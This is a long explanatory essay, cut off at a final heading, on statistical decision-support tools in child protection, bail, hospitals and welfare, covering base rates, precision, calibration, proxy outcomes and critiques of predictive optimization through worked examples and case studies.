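# Algorithm-supported decisions in sensitive domains: scarce data, social setting, and human correction

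## What algorithmic decision support is and where it is used

Algorithmic decision support is software that gives a score, recommendation or summary to a professional (the user), who then makes the final decision about someone else (the affected person). Its users include child protection caseworkers, judges, doctors and welfare officials. The output usually comes from a statistical model, a formula that a developer has fitted to records of past cases to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new case. The formula may be a sum of points that fits on a sheet of paper or a machine-learning model with hundreds of inputs.

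### One call to a hotline

Suppose a teacher calls a county's child-protection hotline about a six-year-old boy who has come to school hungry for two weeks and has a bruise on his arm today. Real screening tools work much as in this invented example.

The call screener types in the names of the boy and his parents. The software searches the county's databases and finds two earlier reports on the mother, which the county closed without a finding of neglect, a jail booking for the father three years ago, and a record of treatment at a public mental-health clinic. A model turns these entries into a score from 1 to 20, and the boy gets 17. The news site StateScoop describes this scale for the tool that call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have had since 2016. The developer trained the model to predict placement in foster care within two years of a call. This recorded outcome, the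 model's target, is a proxy for serious harm to the child, which the county cares about but no database records reliably.

The screener now has the score and the teacher's account. She also knows from the teacher that the boy's grandmother moved in last week and has started bringing him to school. Researchers call a fact like this, which the model lacks, private information. The screener can close the report, perhaps with a referral to a food bank, or send an investigator to the home. She sends the investigator, who finds an empty fridge and a bruise from a fall in the playground. The family gets help with groceries. Two years later the boy still lives with his mother, and the database records "no placement" for him. When the developer next refits the model, the training data will include that record, although nobody knows what would have happened without the visit.

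The score of 17 is a prediction, but the decision to send an investigator also depends on things that no score includes: how much a needless visit hurts a family, how bad it is to miss a child in danger, how many investigators are free, and whether a visit would do any good. Suppose the county considers leaving a child in danger *k* times as bad as a needless investigation, and assume, optimistically, that an investigation always ends the danger. If *p* is the probability of danger, investigating is the better choice when *pk* > 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* > 1/(1 + *k*). The threshold is 10 per cent if *k* = 9 and 25 per cent if *k* = 3. Two counties could therefore buy the same model, trust it equally and treat the same boy differently without either making a mistake. If investigations often fail to help, the threshold goes up, however accurate the model is.

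The county would have automated the decision if the software had opened an investigation for every score above 15 and no screener could have stopped it. Australia's social security agency, Centrelink, did something similar with benefit debts in the scheme known as Robodebt. Software spread people's yearly income evenly over fortnights, compared the result with the income they had reported, and generated debt notices, many of them wrong.

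Laws in several places distinguish between decisions made with algorithmic support and decisions made by automated processing alone. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that are based solely on automated processing. Britain loosened its version in 2025 and now allows such decisions under conditions that include meaningful human review. In March 2026 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, after talking to more than 30 employers, concluded that most did not recognise that they were making solely automated decisions. Human involvement may also add little if the person approves whatever the system recommends. Automation bias, the tendency to favour automated advice over available contrary information, increases this risk.

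All this is harder in sensitive domains. An unwarranted removal can damage a child for life, and so can a missed case of abuse. A court can later reverse a removal, but it can't restore the months the family spent apart. The people affected have little power. The mother in the example did not ask for a score, cannot see it and may never learn that it exists. Contact with the system is also common. Network for Public Health Law's *Equity Concerns and Recommendations to Support Fair Practices* (2025) gives an estimate that child protective services investigate 37.4 per cent of all US children, and 53 per cent of Black children, before they turn eighteen. Yet the outcomes that the state most wants to prevent are rare, and people dispute what counts as one. Two trained caseworkers can look at the same empty fridge and disagree about whether it shows neglect or poverty. Finally, a court that takes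 a child away has to give grounds that the parents can contest, and a score of 17 is hardly a ground, since it doesn't identify anything in particular that the mother did.

### Reading a table of 1,000 cases

The usual measures of how good such a score is all come from one small table. In another invented example, the county receives 1,000 calls like the teacher's and flags every call that scores 17 or more.

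| | Child enters foster care within two years | Child does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 35 | 95 | 130 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 855 | 870 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases in which the outcome occurs, here 50 in 1,000, or 5 per cent. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the outcome that the tool flags, here 35 of 50, or 70 per cent. Specificity is the share of cases without the outcome that the tool does not flag, here 855 of 950, or 90 per cent.

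Both figures are calculated from known outcomes, but the screener cannot know the outcome on the day of the call. She needs the precision, also called positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged cases in which the outcome occurs. Here it is 35 of 130, about 27 per cent, so nearly three in four flagged families would not have a child placed in care. Precision also depends on the base rate. If 200 of the 1,000 children went into care, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a precision of 64 per cent.

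Accuracy, the share of calls the tool sorts correctly, is 89 per cent in the table. A tool that flagged nobody would reach 95 per cent, so accuracy is a poor basis for deciding which tool to buy.

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. For example, among the cases to which it gives a probability of 27 per cent, about 27 per cent should turn out to have the outcome. If the model showed the screener a probability of 50 per cent for each of the 130 flagged calls, the table would not change, but the screener would believe the danger to be almost twice what it is. Even a well-calibrated model can be useless for telling one call from another, as it would be if it gave every call the base rate of 5 per cent.

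AUC (area under the curve) measures that second ability. It is the probability that the model scores a random case with the outcome above a random case without it, with ties counting half; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The table gives 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs of one child who went into care and one who did not. If we use only the flag, the child who went into care is flagged and the other is not in 35 × 855 = 29,925 pairs, and the reverse is true in 15 × 95 = 1,425. The remaining 16,150 pairs are ties and contribute 8,075, so the AUC is (29,925 + 8,075) / 47,500 = 0.80. Using the full scale from 1 to 20 would probably raise it a little by breaking some of the ties. The same tool can therefore have an AUC of 0.80 and a precision of 27 per cent, and a buyer who is told only the AUC will probably expect far fewer false alarms than the screener will see.

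### Meehl's comparison of clinicians and formulas

Formulas of this sort are older than computers. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace the first test of one to 1928, when the sociologist Burgess studied 3,000 men on parole from Illinois prisons. Burgess counted how many of 21 facts about each man, such as his age and the nature of his crime, were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made forecasts. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they made no prediction for a sizable fraction of the men.

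By 1954 there were about 20 such comparisons. That year Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota who also practised psychotherapy, reviewed them in his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He asked only whether a given set of facts about a person should be combined by a professional in the head (clinical prediction) or by a fixed procedure (statistical or mechanical prediction). The facts could include subjective judgements. In one of the studies, by Wittman in 1941, the formula combined 30 ratings, some of them psychiatrists' rather vague impressions, to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock. It correctly identified 85 per cent of those who did not improve, while the psychiatric staff identified 49 per cent. The staff evidently noticed things that mattered, but the formula was better at combining them.

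Grove and Meehl later found that the formula did as well as the professionals or better in all of the early studies. Their own tally covers 136 studies in medicine, psychology, education and criminal justice. They called a result decisive if the gap was at least as large as that between 50 and 60 per cent correct. The formula did better in 64 studies, the two were roughly equal in 64, and the professionals did better in 8, which had no obvious feature in common. The professionals did not do better overall, even though in most of the studies they had all the information used in the formula and more. This is a reason to doubt that the grandmother in the hotline case settles the matter in the screener's favour.

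The tally supports only limited conclusions. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that Meehl's problems require a small set of possible outcomes and machine-readable data, and that the comparison judges predictions only on average. Hotline screening fits the first condition well enough, since the choice is whether to investigate, and partly fits the second. A family might object to judging predictions on average because its interest is in its own case. Soon after the book, Meehl wrote that theory and introspection about his own work as a therapist had led him to credit the clinician with certain unique powers.

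Taken at face value, the result supports letting the formula make the prediction. Most institutions drew the milder conclusion that unaided judgment is less accurate, so professionals should see a formula's answer before they decide. This is understandable, since the law calls for an accountable person, the professional may know something that is not in the file, and Grove and Meehl complain that most practitioners still trusted their own judgment after 66 years of contrary findings. Combining the score with professional judgment seemed to offer the benefits of both.

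Grove and Meehl rejected this, calling "we use both" a "plausible-sounding, middle-of-the-road 'compromise'". When the formula and the screener disagree about the boy, only one of the two judgments can be followed. The mixture is also no longer a mechanical prediction. Vrieze (2016), in *Clinstix*, a set of university lecture notes, treats reproducibility as the defining feature of the mechanical method, meaning that the same inputs always give the same outcome. A score that a screener may adjust lacks that property. The tally of 64, 64 and 8 compares the accuracy of two predictions. It does not measure how well people do when they see the formula's answer and may depart from it, which is the arrangement that agencies later adopted.

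### Courts, hospitals, welfare offices and child protection

Burgess's field still uses points formulas. Since January 2017, judges in New Jersey have received the Public Safety Assessment when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. It uses the defendant's age and criminal history to score the risk of a missed court date and the risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6, and separately flags the risk of violence. Judges may depart from the resulting recommendation, but state law then requires them to explain why.

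In medicine the user often has minutes rather than days to decide. By 2021 hundreds of US hospitals had installed a sepsis alert from Epic, the company that supplies their electronic records. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model recalculates each patient's risk score every 15 minutes, and a nurse or doctor decides whether to examine the patient and start treatment. Welfare offices have mostly wanted help choosing whom to check. From 2017 to 2021 the city of Rotterdam ranked welfare recipients by estimated risk of breaking the benefit rules and called in people near the top for re-examination. An official then decided whether they kept their benefits.

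The current push for algorithmic decision support in US child protection comes from the federal government. On 28 May 2026 the Administration for Children and Families (ACF), the part of the health department that funds state child welfare work, announced $6 million for pilots. Its funding notice, *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026), provides for ten awards of $400,000 to $600,000 over three years, open only to state, territorial and tribal child welfare agencies. The listed uses include making hotline intake decisions more consistent, flagging high-risk cases during investigations, scoring risk for quality assurance, and matching children with foster families.

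The Administration for Children and Families (ACF) makes a case for the funding that is close to Meehl's. Its notice describes professional judgment as critical but "prone to error when used on its own", especially in agencies with high staff turnover and large caseloads. Most risk tools in child welfare are manual forms that a caseworker has to fill in (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), an ACF issue brief from March, says the fixed questions and weights in these forms have "minimal predictive accuracy", while automated models are more accurate, more consistent and quicker. ACF is arguing here for tools it funds. The brief is more careful about safety and disparities, and credits the tools only with "the potential" to improve them.

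StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions* reports that in August the agency chose eight states, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation from 21 applications. The head of ACF, Alex Adams, told the site that the projects "focus on decision support, not decision making". Nebraska, one of the eight states, plans to build and maintain its own models instead of buying a vendor's system, according to Nebraska DHHS's *Nebraska Selected for Federal Grant to Advance Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare* (2026).

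Estimates of how many agencies already work this way differ. StateScoop reports "only a handful", whereas the ACLU's *Family Surveillance by Algorithm* (2021) found jurisdictions in at least 11 states using predictive tools five years earlier. Critics have long objected to surveillance and racial bias in such systems. To the extent the law permits, the notice bars grantees from spending the money on research related to diversity, equity and inclusion, so an agency that wants to compare its model's error rates for Black and white families may first have to establish whether the ban covers that comparison.

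The notice requires every grantee to monitor its model over time. Agencies must explain how they will re-examine the variables' weights, set risk thresholds, and check that the thresholds suit the jurisdiction, "including opportunities for clinical overrides".

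## Choosing the decision to support and the outcome to predict

Before setting variable weights and risk thresholds, an agency has to pick a decision for the tool to support, work out what its staff will do differently when a score is high, and find a recorded outcome close to what it cares about. If it starts with an outcome because its database happens to hold one, it can end up with a good prediction that nobody can act on.

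### The decision and the action

Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, suggest describing the decision together with the ones before and after it. When a teacher decides to call a child welfare hotline, a screener decides whether to send an investigator, and later a caseworker may decide whether to offer the family services. Each decision may need a different prediction. The chance that a child will enter foster care within two years gives the screener some idea of how troubled the family is, but little idea of whether an investigator needs to visit tonight.

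The score also has to be able to change what the screener does. Suppose screeners receive 1,000 calls. The law requires a visit for 300 of them, and screeners would close another 500 whatever the score. The model can then improve at most 200 decisions. If it ranks those 200 calls badly, it won't help screeners, even if its AUC over all 1,000 is high.

For some decisions, a good forecast is enough. The standard example is whether to take an umbrella. Carrying it doesn't change the chance of rain, and everybody knows what an umbrella does when it rains. Kleinberg and colleagues, who gave this example, think many policy problems are like it. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) reports finding none among the problems it examined, where choosing the best action also required knowing what the action would do. Investigating a family differs from carrying an umbrella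 because it may or may not change the outcome, and it burdens the family either way.

### Health costs as a proxy for illness

The best-known failure of a proxy comes from medicine. US health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients with complex health needs for programmes of extra care. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used algorithm that predicted each patient's health care costs. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where one of the researchers then taught, patients at or above the 97th percentile of the score qualified automatically, and enrolment between the 55th and 96th percentiles depended on input from the patient's doctor.

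Healthcare Innovation's *The NIHCM Asks* reports that the researchers had the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, so they could compare the health of patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had on average 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients. This gap arose because the model predicted spending. Black patients had worse access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients, and even a model that predicted spending more accurately would have given them lower scores.

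To see how much it mattered, the researchers simulated a fairer enrolment. According to NIHCM, a US health-policy foundation, they replaced patients above the threshold with less healthy Black patients from below it until the marginal patients on both sides were equally healthy. The Black share of patients receiving extra help rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. These figures come from swapping patients, so a retrained model would not necessarily reproduce them exactly. Black patients made up only about 12 per cent of the sample, so an auditor who compared 12 with 17.7 would have found them over-represented in the programme and might have ended the audit.

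The researchers also tried other targets, and judged each by how much it reduced the excess illness of Black patients at a given score. A model that used both health and spending reduced the bias significantly. Healthcare Dive reports that they also suggested replacing cost with a measure of health, such as the number of active chronic conditions. Cost was a plausible target because sick people do cost more, and it might even be the right one for a programme whose only aim was to save money, but it was wrong for a programme meant to find the sickest patients.

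### Foster-care placement as a proxy for maltreatment

The main evidence for using placement as the target of Allegheny County's tool is a 2020 validation by Vaithianathan and colleagues, which Coston and colleagues describe. Children who scored higher at the time of a call also had a higher risk of a later emergency visit or hospital stay for an injury. Vaithianathan and colleagues concluded that placement is a reasonable proxy for harm. This is better evidence than a check against the agency's own files, because hospital staff record injuries for their own purposes. But it mostly concerns physical harm. A lack of food at home seldom sends a child to the emergency room, so the result is weaker evidence about neglect.

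Placement is also a decision by the agency and a court. If they remove poor children from their families more readily than richer children in the same danger, a model that predicts placement perfectly will repeat the pattern. The county can observe whether a call leads to placement only if a screener sent an investigator, a problem known as selective labels.

The obvious alternative is re-referral, another call about the same child within, say, six months. The county can observe this for every call, including those it closed. Coston and colleagues point out that people may call again about a child who is safe, or fail to call about one who isn't, and that they are more likely to report poor families and families of colour than other families at the same level of risk. Placement is probably closer to serious harm, but its record is less complete. A developer can fit a model to each outcome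 and have experienced caseworkers read the files on which the two models disagree most.

With either target, a visit can change the outcome being predicted. If a visit leads to services that keep a family together, the record shows a good outcome. A model fitted to such records without allowing for the visit's effect will give similar families low scores, and screeners who follow it will close the reports of families who would have benefited from a visit.

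### Risk and benefit

A person's risk is the chance of a bad outcome if nobody acts. The benefit of acting is how much it lowers that chance. In an invented example, a county has one free place on a programme of weekly home visits by a nurse, and three families who could use it.

| Family | Risk of serious harm without visits | Risk with visits | Harm prevented per 100 such families |
|---|---|---|---|
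| A | 60% | 57% | 3 |
| B | 40% | 20% | 20 |
| C | 15% | 5% | 10 |

A risk score ranks family A first for a place in a nurse-visiting program, but the danger to that family comes from a violent former partner, and a visiting nurse can do little about him. Family B would benefit most from the place, and even family C would benefit more than A.

The earlier rule, to act when *p* > 1/(1 + *k*), applies only if the action always ends the danger. If the action ends only a share *e* of the danger, the threshold rises and the rule becomes *p* > 1/(1 + *ek*). With *k* = 9, and *e* at 5 per cent for family A, 50 per cent for B and 67 per cent for C, the thresholds are about 69, 18 and 14 per cent. The programme is therefore justified for family C at a risk of 15 per cent, but not for family A at 60 per cent. Family A needs a different kind of help, perhaps a court order against the former partner.

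If *e* were the same for everyone, ranking families by risk would also rank them by benefit, and a risk score would be enough. The main question is how much *e* varies and whether anybody knows. Wang and colleagues give the example of a student with a high predicted risk of dropping out of school who is about to move to another city, so tutoring won't keep her from leaving.

Estimating *e* is much harder than estimating *p*, because an agency can't observe the same family both with and without the visits. It has to either randomise the help or assume that its records contain everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. A randomised trial of a hotline score, such as the one in Colorado, can show whether giving screeners the score helps children on average. To learn which families gain from an investigation, an agency would have to randomise investigations, which few would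 dare to do for serious reports.

### Goals that a single target leaves out

A good estimate of benefit doesn't settle who should get the place. A county may think it owes the most to the child in greatest danger, even if it can do the least for that child. Whether to put danger or benefit first is a question of values, which more data on *e* can't resolve.

Most agencies have several goals at once. A hotline is supposed to catch both immediate danger and slow neglect, and a model trained on only one of them can look better in an evaluation than it is for both goals together. Researchers call this omitted payoff bias. Sometimes people notice a missing goal only when they consider how others will respond. Wang and colleagues describe a proposal to allocate donor kidneys by predicting how long each patient would live after a transplant. Patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have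 been more likely to get a transplant, which would have given people with kidney disease a reason to take less care of their health. The proposal failed partly for this reason.

Equity doesn't follow from accuracy either. If two groups have different base rates, a calibrated model that makes errors cannot in general have the same false positive rate in both, so somebody has to decide which kind of equality matters more at the hotline. A developer can build some goals into the target, for example by predicting illness instead of cost. Legal limits, such as a parent's right to a hearing, belong in rules that no score can override, because a county can't trade them for a gain in AUC the way it may trade needless visits against missed danger.

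### The case against predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues think these problems together justify a presumption against predictive optimization, which they define as using machine learning to predict individuals' future outcomes and making decisions about those individuals based on the predictions. They collected 47 possible examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and examined eight consequential ones that were still in use, including Allegheny's hotline tool and COMPAS, a risk tool for US courts.

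Wang and colleagues argue that a tool has to be accurate, fair and efficient to be legitimate, because developers present the tools that way and the public has gone along with them on that understanding. They offer this modest standard only as a minimum.

They argue that seven problems undercut the promises. Good predictions may not lead to good actions, and targets may not match what people care about. The training data often differ from the cases in which an agency uses the tool. Social outcomes are also hard to predict. COMPAS, with access to 137 features, was hardly better than a linear model with two features, and no better than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. The remaining problems are that tools perform unequally across groups, people can't effectively contest their scores, and people change their behaviour to get better ones.

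The argument also depends on these problems being hard to avoid. Wang and colleagues trace each one to an ordinary step in building a model, and they report at least partial evidence of all seven in all eight tools. Partial evidence can mean research on a closely related tool or their own analysis, so this support is weaker than it looks. For Velogica, a life-insurance tool, all seven entries are partial. They attribute the gaps largely to vendors' secrecy and a shortage of published research, which is a reasonable explanation, but the claim about those tools remains unproven. They also accept that developers can fix some of the problems, for example by using a simple model that people can contest, but they argue that each fix gives up some of the low cost and convenience that made the tool attractive.

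Wang, Kapoor and colleagues conclude that developers should have to show why a tool is not harmful before anyone deploys it, and they supply 27 questions for this purpose. In their 2023 draft, they called predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate". In the abstract of the journal version (2024), they instead write that the concerns they raise cause it "to fail on its own terms".

People still make predictions when the tool is removed. A judge who detains a defendant is guessing what the defendant would do if released, and another judge may guess differently on the same facts. Wang and colleagues themselves describe human judgment as noisy, costly and biased, and Grove and Meehl found that professionals rarely beat a formula. A judge may also be predicting the wrong outcome, which is harder to check because nobody has written down what the judge is trying to predict.

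This seems a good reply to the complaint about accuracy, but it is much less convincing on targets and actions. The cost algorithm could apply the same standard to every patient, but the standard was wrong. As Coston and colleagues put it, a measure can be reliable without being valid. The reply also leaves out alternatives other than unaided judgment. Wang and colleagues mention simple published rules, lotteries among people who meet a minimum standard (though not for bail), and making the help less scarce.

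It is less clear how far all this applies to decision support. Wang and colleagues say that their argument is stronger the more closely a tool fits their definition, and a score that a screener weighs alongside a teacher's account only partly fits it. They also hold tools that impose burdens to a higher standard than tools that hand out opportunities. It seems right that the burden of proof should be heavier for a tool that sends investigators to people's homes than for one that offers them a nurse.

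### Better prediction or more capacity

*The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Perdomo, 2023) works out when an agency should expand access to its help instead of improving its predictions. The intuition is that when most people would benefit, helping two of them is better than working hard to find the one who would benefit most. The paper defines the prediction-access ratio as the gain from slightly wider access divided by the gain from slightly better prediction. In its simplest model, where the gains from help follow a normal distribution, the ratio is γ/α, where α is the share of the population that the agency can help and γ² is the share of the variation in people's gains that the predictor explains. If the predictor explains 4 per cent of the variation (γ = 0.2) and the agency can help 2 per cent of people, the ratio is 10. The agency should then expand access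 unless doing so costs more than ten times as much as improving the prediction.

In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) ask a similar question about finding the people in greatest need, and test their answer on records of 274,515 German jobseekers. Their model predicted how long each person would stay unemployed and explained 15 per cent of the variation (an R² of 0.15), which is typical for social outcomes. About 15 per cent of spells lasted more than a year, the German definition of long-term unemployment. An employment office that could screen 10 per cent of jobseekers would reach 28 per cent of the long-term cases with the model, against 10 per cent if it chose at random. To reach three quarters of the long-term cases, it would have to screen roughly 40 per cent of jobseekers.

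So even a weak model was useful, but improving it further helped less. In the mathematical version, if R² is between 0.15 and 0.85 and the office can screen no more people than are in need, a small increase in capacity helps the office find at least as many additional people in need as an equal increase in R². Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues therefore call prediction a first- and last-mile effort, valuable when a model explains almost none or almost all of the variation in outcomes. They also trained a decision tree small enough to fit on a single sheet of paper. Its R² was 5 per cent lower, but it found only 1 to 8 per cent fewer of the people in need.

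Equal increases in R² and capacity can differ in cost, since a point of R² might come from one data-sharing agreement while a point of capacity means interviewing another 1 per cent of all jobseekers every year. Both analyses leave the agency to supply the costs. They also concern help that does little or no harm to those who don't need it, and Perdomo explicitly excludes interventions whose effects are less clear. His result therefore supports providing more nurses and more groceries, but not more investigations. In the table of 1,000 calls, most of the flagged families were already false alarms, and if a county used extra investigators to go further down the list, an even larger share of its visits would probably be needless.

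### Questions that should stop a project

Two frameworks turn these concerns into questions for an agency to answer before it builds or buys anything. Coston and colleagues sketch a protocol around validity, which they define as whether a model predicts what its users think it predicts. They treat validity as a precondition for fairness and other values. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026), from a task force led by a former chief justice of Texas, covers the process from defining the problem to yearly reassessment.

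Neither framework contains numerical cut-offs, and a determined agency could write its way past most of the questions. The Council's worked examples from September, *Critical Case Studies* (2026), use hypothetical cases, so they don't show whether the framework has ever stopped a real project. The questions are still good ones, and an unsatisfactory answer to any of these five should be enough to halt the work:

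1. What problem will the tool solve, and by what mechanism? The Council on Criminal Justice wants the agency to say why a solution without AI wouldn't work as well and how large an improvement would justify the money. An agency that can't explain this should pause.
2. What would the agency ask an oracle that knew the future, and how far is the recorded outcome from the answer? Coston and colleagues would have the hotline ask whether the child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. They then ask for which families the recorded outcome is likely to diverge from the truth. If the gap is widest for the families the tool will flag most often, the agency needs another target.
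3. Does the action help the people who will get high scores? If nobody knows, the agency should study the action before it ranks people for it.
4. Does the tool cross a legal or moral line? The Council's screen has six questions, including whether the system decides about someone's liberty without the possibility of substantial human review and whether it impairs the right to contest a decision. A yes rules the tool out unless the agency can remove the feature or adequately reduce the risk.
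5. Does the tool beat the best other use of the same money? The Council's phrase is "Compare to alternatives, not to nothing." Any tool that influences detention, bail or sentencing is likely to count as a substantial risk. If its expected benefit is low, the Council puts it in a class called "generally avoid", which an agency can leave only by assessing the alternatives and justifying its choice in writing.

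## Working with rare outcomes and few records

Few children die of abuse and few psychiatric patients die by suicide, so even a large database contains few examples of the outcomes an agency most wants to prevent. As a result, most of a tool's alarms are false, and it is hard to measure how well the tool works.

### Why most alarms are false

The tool from the table of 1,000 calls had a sensitivity of 70 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent. Suppose we use it to predict serious harm, which is rarer than foster care and happens to 100 of 10,000 children, a base rate of 1 per cent.

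| | Harmed | Not harmed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 990 | 1,060 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 8,910 | 8,940 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The tool catches 70 of the 100 harmed children. It also flags 990 of the other 9,900, so 70 of its 1,060 flags are correct, a precision of 6.6 per cent. At a base rate of 5 per cent, the same tool had a precision of 27 per cent.

The effect is easier to see in odds. The positive likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by the share of unharmed children whom the tool flags, here 0.70 / 0.10 = 7. A flag multiplies the odds of harm by this ratio, so odds of 1 to 99 become 7 to 99, which is a probability of 7 in 106, or 6.6 per cent again. For a flag to be right half the time at this base rate, the ratio would have to be 99, so the tool would have to catch the same 70 children while flagging only 0.7 per cent of unharmed children.

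The tool can still be useful with a precision of 6.6 per cent, because the flagged tenth of the children includes 70 per cent of those who come to harm. If an investigation always ends the danger, investigating every flagged family is worthwhile when missing a harmed child is more than 14 times as bad as a needless visit (990 / 70). The threshold would be much lower for a phone call or an offer of groceries. Another concern is the 30 harmed children whom the tool did not flag, since a screener may take a low score as a reason to stop looking.

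### Project AURA in Los Angeles

In Project AURA (Approach to Understanding Risk Assessment), Los Angeles County's child welfare department and the software company SAS built a model to score how likely a tragic outcome was for children already in contact with the department. Nash (2017), in *Examination of Using Structured Decision Making® and Predictive Analytics*, reported the results to the county's Board of Supervisors. The pilot, which ended in October 2014, correctly detected 171 high-risk cases and produced 3,829 false positives, a precision of 4.3 per cent. Nash, a retired judge who headed the county's Office of Child Protection, thought so many false positives could overwhelm the system. He also objected that SAS's model was proprietary, so nobody outside the company could see how the variables affected a score. The department dropped the project.

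These two numbers are not enough to judge AURA. Nash gives neither the number of tragedies that the model missed nor the number of children it scored, so readers can't calculate its sensitivity or the base rate. The two counts add up to exactly 4,000, which suggests that the length of the list was set in advance, and a shorter list might have had higher precision. Nash also describes the false positives as children who were not at risk, but the records can't establish that, because a child who had a one-in-five chance of serious injury and escaped it would also count as a false positive.

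The same report has better figures for an older tool. Structured Decision Making is a set of forms that caseworkers fill in, and all 58 Californian counties used it at the time. In 2014 its developers checked what had happened to families within 18 months of a risk rating:

| Risk rating | New investigation | Substantiated maltreatment | Child removed from home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 16.9% | 5.2% | 1.5% |
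| Moderate | 31.3% | 11.3% | 4.4% |
| High | 43.3% | 17.8% | 8.8% |
| Very high | 49.4% | 22.9% | 13.4% |

Families with a very high rating were about three times as likely as families with a low rating to have a new investigation, and about nine times as likely to have a child removed into care. In relative terms, the form separated families best on the rarest outcome. But precision was lower for removals, at 13 per cent, than for new investigations, at 49 per cent. An official who compared only precision would choose new investigations as the target, although they are probably the furthest of the three outcomes from serious harm.

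The county also looked back at children who had suffered a critical incident or died. Of those who died, 142 had been rated high or very high and 112 (44 per cent) low or moderate. The analysis included only cases with these outcomes, so it cannot be used to calculate precision.

A correct warning may not help either. The county had commissioned the report after the death of an 11-year-old boy, Yonatan A., whose family the form had rated as high risk in four separate investigations. Nash concluded that the tool seemed to have rated the risk correctly, and asked what the department had done about it. Los Angeles later tried again with a new model, which the department started using in three offices in August 2021, this time as part of a wider effort to support difficult investigations (Los Angeles County DCFS, *The Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Pilot*, 2022).

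### Suicide prediction

Researchers who try to predict suicide have far more data than one county does. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies covering 35 million records and 249,000 instances of suicide or self-harm. In the studies that followed whole groups of patients, the models identified 45 per cent of suicides with a specificity of 95 per cent. At a base rate of 0.7 per cent a year, this gives a precision of 6 per cent.

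Individual studies often have much better results, largely because of how researchers choose the patients. A case-control study compares people who have harmed themselves with people who have not, and the two groups may be the same size. In one study of 600 children in US emergency departments, 47 per cent had harmed themselves, and the model had a precision of 90 per cent. At a base rate of 1.5 per cent, Spittal and colleagues' figure for self-harm in the general population, the same likelihood ratio would give a precision of about 14 per cent. The design also seems to inflate AUC, which for self-harm averaged 0.93 in the case-control studies and 0.80 in the others.

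Spittal and colleagues also calculated the precision of a model with a likelihood ratio of 10, about the best they found. It would be 0.1 per cent for suicide in the general population, 17 per cent for suicide in the year after hospital treatment for self-harm, and 66 per cent for repeated self-harm among the same patients. The last figure would be lower for the next few days or weeks, which hospitals mostly need to know about, because the base rate is lower over a shorter period.

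Spittal and colleagues conclude that the models are no better than the older paper scales, and not accurate enough for screening or for deciding who gets intensive treatment. They would instead give every patient who comes to hospital after self-harm an assessment of needs, treatment for risk factors that can change, and aftercare that is known to work. Their conclusion seems right for scarce hospital beds, since most of the beds would go to people who didn't need them and most of the people who later died would not get one. It is less convincing for cheap help. In one large study, the 5 per cent of patients with the highest scores accounted for 48 per cent of suicides over the next 90 days, and Spittal and colleagues mention a simulation in which active contact with patients after they leave could be cost-effective under some conditions.

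Other researchers still see a role for such models in narrower groups. *Redevelopment and validation of clinical risk assessment models for suicide* presents the OxMIS2 models for people with schizophrenia-spectrum or bipolar disorders. The models held up when their developers tested them on a second national population, in Finland. National registers don't record suicidal thoughts or hopelessness, so the developers want doctors to use the models only alongside such information.

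### Ten children out of fourteen

The examples so far take a tool's sensitivity as given, but in practice it has to be estimated from a test. Suppose a county tries a tool on 1,400 past cases in which 14 children came to harm, and the tool flags 10 of the 14. Its estimated sensitivity is 71 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 45 to 88 per cent (by Wilson's method, a standard formula for small counts). The tool may therefore miss anywhere from about one in eight harmed children to more than half. If another tool had flagged 8 of the 14, the county would have almost no reason to prefer either.

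The number of harmed children limits the precision of this estimate. The same test includes 1,386 unharmed children, so an estimated specificity of 90 per cent would be accurate to within 2 percentage points. To estimate the sensitivity to within 5 points, the county would need data on about 310 harmed children, or about 31,000 cases at a base rate of 1 per cent.

Published studies have the same difficulty. In *A proof-of-concept machine learning model for short-term suicide risk stratification*, a study of young people with depression, 20 per cent of the high-risk group attempted suicide, compared with 3.6 per cent of the rest. The high-risk group's risk was 5.5 times as high, but the interval runs from 1.4 to 22. The model probably identifies people at higher risk, but the range is too wide for a clinic to use in planning its staffing.

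### How many cases a model needs

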